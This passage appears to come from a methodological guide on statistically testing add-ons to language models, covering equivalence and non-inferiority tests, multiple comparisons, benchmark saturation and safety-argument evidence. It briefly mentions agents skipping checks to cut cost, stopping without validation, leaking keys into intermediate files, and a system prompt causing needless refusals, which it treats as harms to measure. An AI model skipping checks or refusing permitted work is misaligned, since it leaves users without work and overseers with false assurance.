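Cost per successful task combines the two. If the medicines file raises the pass rate from 95% to 100% and increases the cost of each run by 20%, the cost per passed assertion rises by 14%. But a cheaper run isn't necessarily better, since an agent can save money by skipping its checks.

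### When a changed process makes the outcome safer

The trace audit's own results are the best evidence against treating a changed process as a safer outcome. One skill raised the pass rate on its task by 18 points, although 10 of its 16 labels were for copying text, which the audit classes as destructive. The pass rate fell on only one task, from 100% to 80%, and there the program found nine differences but labeled none of them. The skill for that task ended with an instruction to commit and document the work, and the agent stopped there without validating it, a failure that none of the five patterns covers.

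Yagubyan also found that agents that used the same tools in the same order on most runs completed 90% of tasks correctly, compared with 61% for less consistent agents. But how much the inputs to the tools varied did not predict success. The difference in accuracy doesn't show that making an agent more consistent would make it more accurate, because harder tasks may cause both inconsistency and errors.

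In medical research, a *surrogate endpoint* is a measurement that stands in for the outcome. Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack once seemed certain to save lives, but a large trial in the late 1980s found that they increased deaths.

Sometimes a step in the process is itself harmful. An agent that leaves a secret key in an intermediate file has leaked it whether or not the final answer is correct, so counting such files measures safety directly. In other cases, the developer needs evidence that the process affects the outcome. If the medicines file makes the model ask for a child's weight more often, the developer can test it on harder prompts that produce enough failures to show whether the file also reduces dosing errors, and whether the reduction occurs mainly in conversations where the model asks.

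The developer should choose the main measure before running the test, because each extra measure raises the chance that a useless add-on will show a significant result.

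## Interpreting a small or null difference

A developer may find almost no difference even on a measure chosen in advance. Suppose a model passes 380 of 400 prompts without an add-on and 382 with it, because the add-on repairs 12 answers and breaks 10. The difference is +0.5 percentage points, with a p-value of about 0.7.

The 95% interval for this difference runs from −1.8 to +2.8 points. An add-on that halves the failures would gain 2.5 points, and one that raises them by a third would lose 1.7. The data are compatible with both, so they don't show that the add-on has no effect. Psychologists often make this mistake. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a nonsignificant result.

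Some researchers interpret a null result by calculating the test's power as if the observed difference were the true one, which gives about 7% for the 400 prompts. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this "observed power" adds no information because it depends only on the p-value. In a standard test, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and higher p-values give less, so a nonsignificant result can never have the high observed power that would make it convincing.

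Hoenig and Heisey also warned against treating the minimum detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect. Suppose a test measures a gain of 2 points with a standard error of 1.03. The gain narrowly misses significance, and its 95% confidence interval runs from just below 0 to just above 4 points. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a true gain of 4 points, so a developer who reasons from power would rule out such a gain, even though the interval includes it.

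A power calculation made after a test can still be useful if it doesn't rely on the test's own estimate of the effect. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) argues that such calculations are not automatically invalid and that the usual warnings about them are often poorly explained. For example, if outcomes in the two arms are independent, 400 prompts give about a 46% chance of detecting an add-on that halves a 5% failure rate. That figure fairly describes the test's design, but the interval is a better summary of its result.

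### Equivalence and non-inferiority

To show that an add-on makes little difference, the developer has to reverse the burden of proof. An *equivalence test* starts from the assumption that the difference is large and checks whether the data contradict it. The developer first chooses a margin m, the smallest difference that would matter. The usual method, *two one-sided tests* (TOST), then tests two hypotheses:

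1. The add-on lowers the pass rate by m or more.
2. The add-on raises the pass rate by m or more.

If we reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, the arms are equivalent within m. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies between −m and +m. A *non-inferiority test* tests only the first hypothesis. It suits a developer who wants to rule out harm and would welcome a gain.

The 90% interval for the 400 prompts runs from −1.4 to +2.4 points. This shows non-inferiority at a margin of 2 points, but not equivalence. The medicines test shows neither, because its interval of −4.5 to +14.0 points extends beyond any sensible margin.

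If the true pass rates are equal, the number of items needed is

N = (1.645 + z)² × (b + c) / m²,

where b and c are again the shares of items that the add-on repairs and breaks. For 80% power, z is 0.84 for non-inferiority and 1.28 for equivalence. Equivalence needs the larger value because both tests have to succeed, so each can have only a 10% chance of failing. With true pass rates of 95% in both arms and independent outcomes, b + c is 9.5%. A 2-point margin then requires about 1,470 items for non-inferiority and 2,030 for equivalence. If the arms disagree on only 4% of items, these numbers fall to about 620 and 860. A real improvement also makes non-inferiority easier to show. If the add-on raises the true pass rate from 95% to 96%, about 590 items are enough even with independent outcomes.

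A difference can be statistically significant and still smaller than the equivalence margin. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models' scores differed significantly between the languages, by at most 4.8 points. The scores still counted as equivalent because the study's margin was 10 points. That margin is twice the headroom of a base model that scores 95%.

### Choosing the margin

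The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025, draft for comment) covers the same problem in drug trials. The agency asks companies to set margins before the trial and justify them by what would be acceptable for patients. If no trial of feasible size could rule out a meaningful loss, the company should acknowledge that rather than widen the margin. The agency normally uses a 95% interval instead of 90%, which would raise the numbers above from 1,470 and 2,030 to about 1,860 and 2,500.

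Lakens is more permissive and proposes using the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect when neither theory nor practical needs suggest a margin. The agency's rule is better for a safety claim, because under Lakens's proposal a developer could get a more lenient margin by running a smaller test.

A fixed non-inferiority margin becomes more lenient as the baseline rises. A two-point drop means 40% more failures at a baseline of 95%, but three times as many at 99%. Limiting the increase to 40% at a baseline of 99% would require a margin of 0.4 points, and about 7,650 items to show non-inferiority with independent outcomes.

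The equivalence margin should be smaller than the effect the developer wants to rule out. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of extended reasoning in language models, reported equivalence within 5 points. It acknowledged that 5 points was also its threshold for the effect in question, so the result did not rule out an effect of that size.

### Equal models or a blunt test?

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate ten models' answers to 62 questions. The raters scored how faithfully each answer matched an expert's reference answer, from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the scores to a deviation between 0% and 100%. Claude and Gemini deviated by 47% and 49%, and the other eight models by 78% to 81%. All 28 pairs among those eight were equivalent within 5 percentage points, and 24 were equivalent within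 3.

These eight models were the lowest-rated, averaging only 1.8 to 1.9 out of 5, although the paper describes them as sharing a "ceiling". The published intervals also don't fit the unpaired test that the paper describes. For the two models furthest apart, at 77.6% and 80.5%, that test would give a p-value of about 0.17, which does not establish equivalence within 5 points. A paired test probably would establish it, because the eight models' scores on the same questions were correlated at about 0.9.

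The rating scale detected a gap of about 30 points between the two groups, but it may have missed differences in quality among the eight models. Raters compared each answer with a single reference, so a good answer that took a different approach could score as badly as a poor one. Aledhari and colleagues list such a "methodological boundary" as one explanation for the similar scores, along with similar training and diminishing returns from better models. Two of the eight, ChatGPT and Copilot, also used the same underlying model. The study is therefore evidence that the eight models were about equally far from the reference answers, but much weaker evidence that they were equally good.

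Drug regulators call a trial's ability to detect real differences *assay sensitivity*. A trial with low assay sensitivity makes treatments look more alike, which raises the risk of falsely declaring them equivalent but not of falsely declaring one superior. The European Medicines Agency considers adding a placebo as a third arm the most direct way to check for this problem. If a drug known to work does not outperform the placebo, finding that a new drug performs as well as the known drug is little evidence that the new drug works.

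AI researchers can similarly check that their test is able to detect a difference. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used the same 635 rules and 5-point margin to compare several models with a stronger one. One model passed the equivalence test and another did not, so the test could distinguish at least some models. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) found that all ten pairs of model designs within one family were equivalent, and showed that the same measurement could detect the advantage of a design outside that family.

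Near a ceiling, this check can confirm only that the test detects harm. At a baseline of 98%, an add-on can gain at most 2 points, so "equivalent within 3 points" means only that the add-on is less than 3 points worse on items like these. Šimkovic and Träuble also found in simulations that intervals can narrow misleadingly near the maximum.

### The saturation index

For public benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues measure this loss of resolution with a *saturation index*:

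S = exp(−R²),

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n},

where s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best models' scores and n is the number of items. An index near 1 means that the gap is small compared with the estimated noise. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which the study classes as high or very high.

The formula uses √n where an ordinary standard error would use n, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, so 1,000 items count as about 32. If the best model scores 98% on 1,000 items and the fifth-best scores 96%, the index is 0.80, or high saturation. With n, the gap would be 2.6 standard errors and the index would be 0.001. Switching to n barely changed how the benchmarks ranked (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category out of the study's five. The index is useful for comparing benchmarks but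 does not establish that the top models are equally good.

The index also doesn't measure how close the scores are to 100%. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish *saturation*, in which the top models are tied near the highest achievable score, from *stagnation*, in which they are tied for any other reason. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applied the index to several kinds of task. Mathematics benchmarks with high saturation had nearly perfect top scores, while most writing benchmarks were saturated well below the maximum. Majumdar attributes the writing result partly to subjective judgments, which no model can predict perfectly.

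### Gains and losses that cancel

An equivalence test compares averages, so it can miss an add-on that helps with some prompts and harms others. Suppose a developer tests two add-ons on 1,000 prompts, with a baseline of 95%:

| | Repaired | Broken | Difference (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First add-on | 2 | 2 | 0 (−0.3 to +0.3) |
| Second add-on | 40 | 40 | 0 (−1.5 to +1.5) |

Both add-ons are equivalent to the bare model within 2 points. But the second may have replaced most of the old failures with new, more serious ones, which is another reason to publish both counts and read the broken answers.

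The 80 disagreements could also be due to chance, since two runs of the bare model would disagree on about 95 prompts if each prompt passed 95% of the time. Running those 80 prompts again with and without the add-on separates the two explanations. Prompts that the add-on broke will keep failing with it and passing without it, while prompts that failed by chance will usually pass both ways.

A non-inferiority test can also check that an add-on raises needless refusals by less than a set margin. If the bare model refuses 0.5% of harmless questions and the add-on does not change that rate, showing that any increase is below 1 point takes about 620 questions with independent outcomes. The cautious system prompt in the earlier example would fail this test because the interval for its increase in needless refusals reached 3.1 points.

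A developer who expects an add-on to block more dangerous answers may want to accept more needless refusals in return. The European Medicines Agency allows such trade-offs in the final assessment, once a trial has demonstrated the benefit, but it does not let companies use an expected benefit to justify a wider margin in advance.

### Why significant gains from small tests are too large

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, studied what happens when researchers report only the significant results of underpowered tests. They defined the *exaggeration ratio* as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. The ratio is 1.12 at 80% power, but it grows quickly once power falls below 50%.

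Suppose an add-on raises the true pass rate from 95% to 97%, and outcomes are independent. A test of 400 prompts has about 30% power. By the normal approximation, a measured gain must be at least 2.7 points to be significant, and significant gains average about 3.6 points, or 1.8 times the true gain. With 1,500 prompts, power rises to 80% and the average significant gain falls to 2.2 points.

With 100 prompts, the exact McNemar test requires at least six net repairs for significance, so any significant gain is at least 6 points. That minimum is three times the true gain and larger than the headroom.

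Very low power can make even the direction of a significant result unreliable. Gelman and Carlin examined a survey in which the most attractive parents appeared to have 8 percentage points more daughters than other parents, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research suggested that any true difference was well below 1 point. Even if it were a full point, a significant result from that survey would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and exaggerate the effect eightfold on average.

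These calculations need a plausible effect size from outside the test, because the test's own estimate may be exaggerated. They also cannot determine the true effect. According to Lakens (2025), Gelman has since described their value as rhetorical and does not use them in practice, although the 2014 paper recommended them more forcefully. A developer who finds a surprisingly large gain in a small test should measure it again on new prompts.

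### Many add-ons, many measures and early stopping

Reporting only the best of many add-ons or measures also exaggerates effects, and the extra false positives call for a correction. Suppose a developer compares four measures and gets p-values of 0.010, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. Three corrections give different answers:

- Bonferroni's method sets the threshold at 0.0125, and only the first result falls below it.
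- Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The first two results pass. It limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, as Bonferroni's method does, but never finds fewer effects.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. It accepts the first three. It suits a first search through many add-ons, if the developer then tests the survivors again.

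Near a ceiling, correcting for multiple comparisons requires many more prompts. If the developer tests 20 add-ons, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0025, and an add-on needs at least ten repairs and no breakages to reach it. If the bare model passes 95% of prompts, the set must contain 200 prompts to include ten failures on average. In Kotawala's comparison of models on an older leaderboard, correcting for 40 comparisons multiplied the number of items needed by 2.11.

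Stopping as soon as a result looks good has a similar effect. If a developer checks a useless add-on after each fifth of the prompts, there is about a 14% chance that at least one check gives a p-value below 0.05. With unlimited data and checks, a useless add-on would eventually produce a significant result.

If the developer plans five equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each check keeps the overall false-positive rate near 5%. *Anytime-valid* tests allow any number of checks. A simple version works like a bet on the discordant pairs. The developer starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 after every repair and by 0.5 after every breakage, and may claim an improvement if the score ever reaches 20. If the add-on has no effect and the pairs are independent, the bet is fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%.

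Eight repairs in a row are enough to reach 20, while an exact one-sided test at a fixed sample size requires only five. Being able to check at any time therefore requires more data. On MMLU-Pro, Kotawala's more sophisticated version required about 2.15 times as many items as a fixed-sample test.

A short written plan, dated before the developer compares the arms, makes these corrections credible. It should state the main measure, the margin, the number of prompts, the planned checks and how failed runs will be handled. Unexpected patterns will still appear, and the developer can test those on new prompts.

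### How much evidence a decision needs

The evidence required depends on what each mistake would cost. In the simplest case, an add-on either works or does nothing. Let B be the benefit of relying on it if it works, and C the loss from relying on it if it doesn't. Relying on it is worthwhile if the probability that it works is greater than

C / (B + C).

With invented costs, the threshold can be very different for three decisions:

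| Decision | B : C | When to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a cheap formatting instruction | 4 : 1 | Probability that it works is above 20% |
| Drop a safeguard against wrong doses | 99 : 1 | Probability that it works is below 1% |
| Claim in a safety argument that an add-on works | 1 : 99 | Probability that it works is above 99% |

In the medicines test, the simpler Bayesian model gave an 88% probability that the file raises the pass rate. That would be enough to justify keeping a file with few drawbacks, but not dropping a safeguard or making a safety claim. The 88% also depends heavily on the prior, so it would be a poor basis for a high-stakes decision.

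The formula doesn't account for possible harm from an add-on. If the evidence of benefit is weak, even an instruction file that uses almost no resources should therefore pass a non-inferiority test before the developer keeps it. If that test would take too many resources, the developer can at least check every broken answer for serious errors.

Justifying the removal of an add-on requires the opposite test, showing that the bare model is non-inferior to the model with the add-on. In the 400-prompt example at the start of this section, the 90% interval indicates that adding the add-on lowers the pass rate by at most 1.4 points, but removing it could lower the rate by 2.4. With a 2-point margin, the data support adding the add-on but not removing it. Shaposhnikov and colleagues advise removing skills that make a negligible difference, but a developer should establish that the difference is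 negligible before removing a safeguard.

A safety argument is a documented case that a system is safe enough to use. If a developer overstates an add-on's benefit in that argument, it may release a more dangerous model or remove another safeguard. The claimed benefit should be the lower end of the confidence interval from a test on new prompts, with a plan written in advance. For the add-on that repaired 10 of 1,000 answers and broke none, the estimated gain is 1 percentage point, but the interval starts at 0.4. The developer can therefore claim 4 fewer failures per 1,000 uses, provided that the test prompts represent actual use. If the system would be safe enough only with 10 fewer, the developer needs a larger test or another safeguard.
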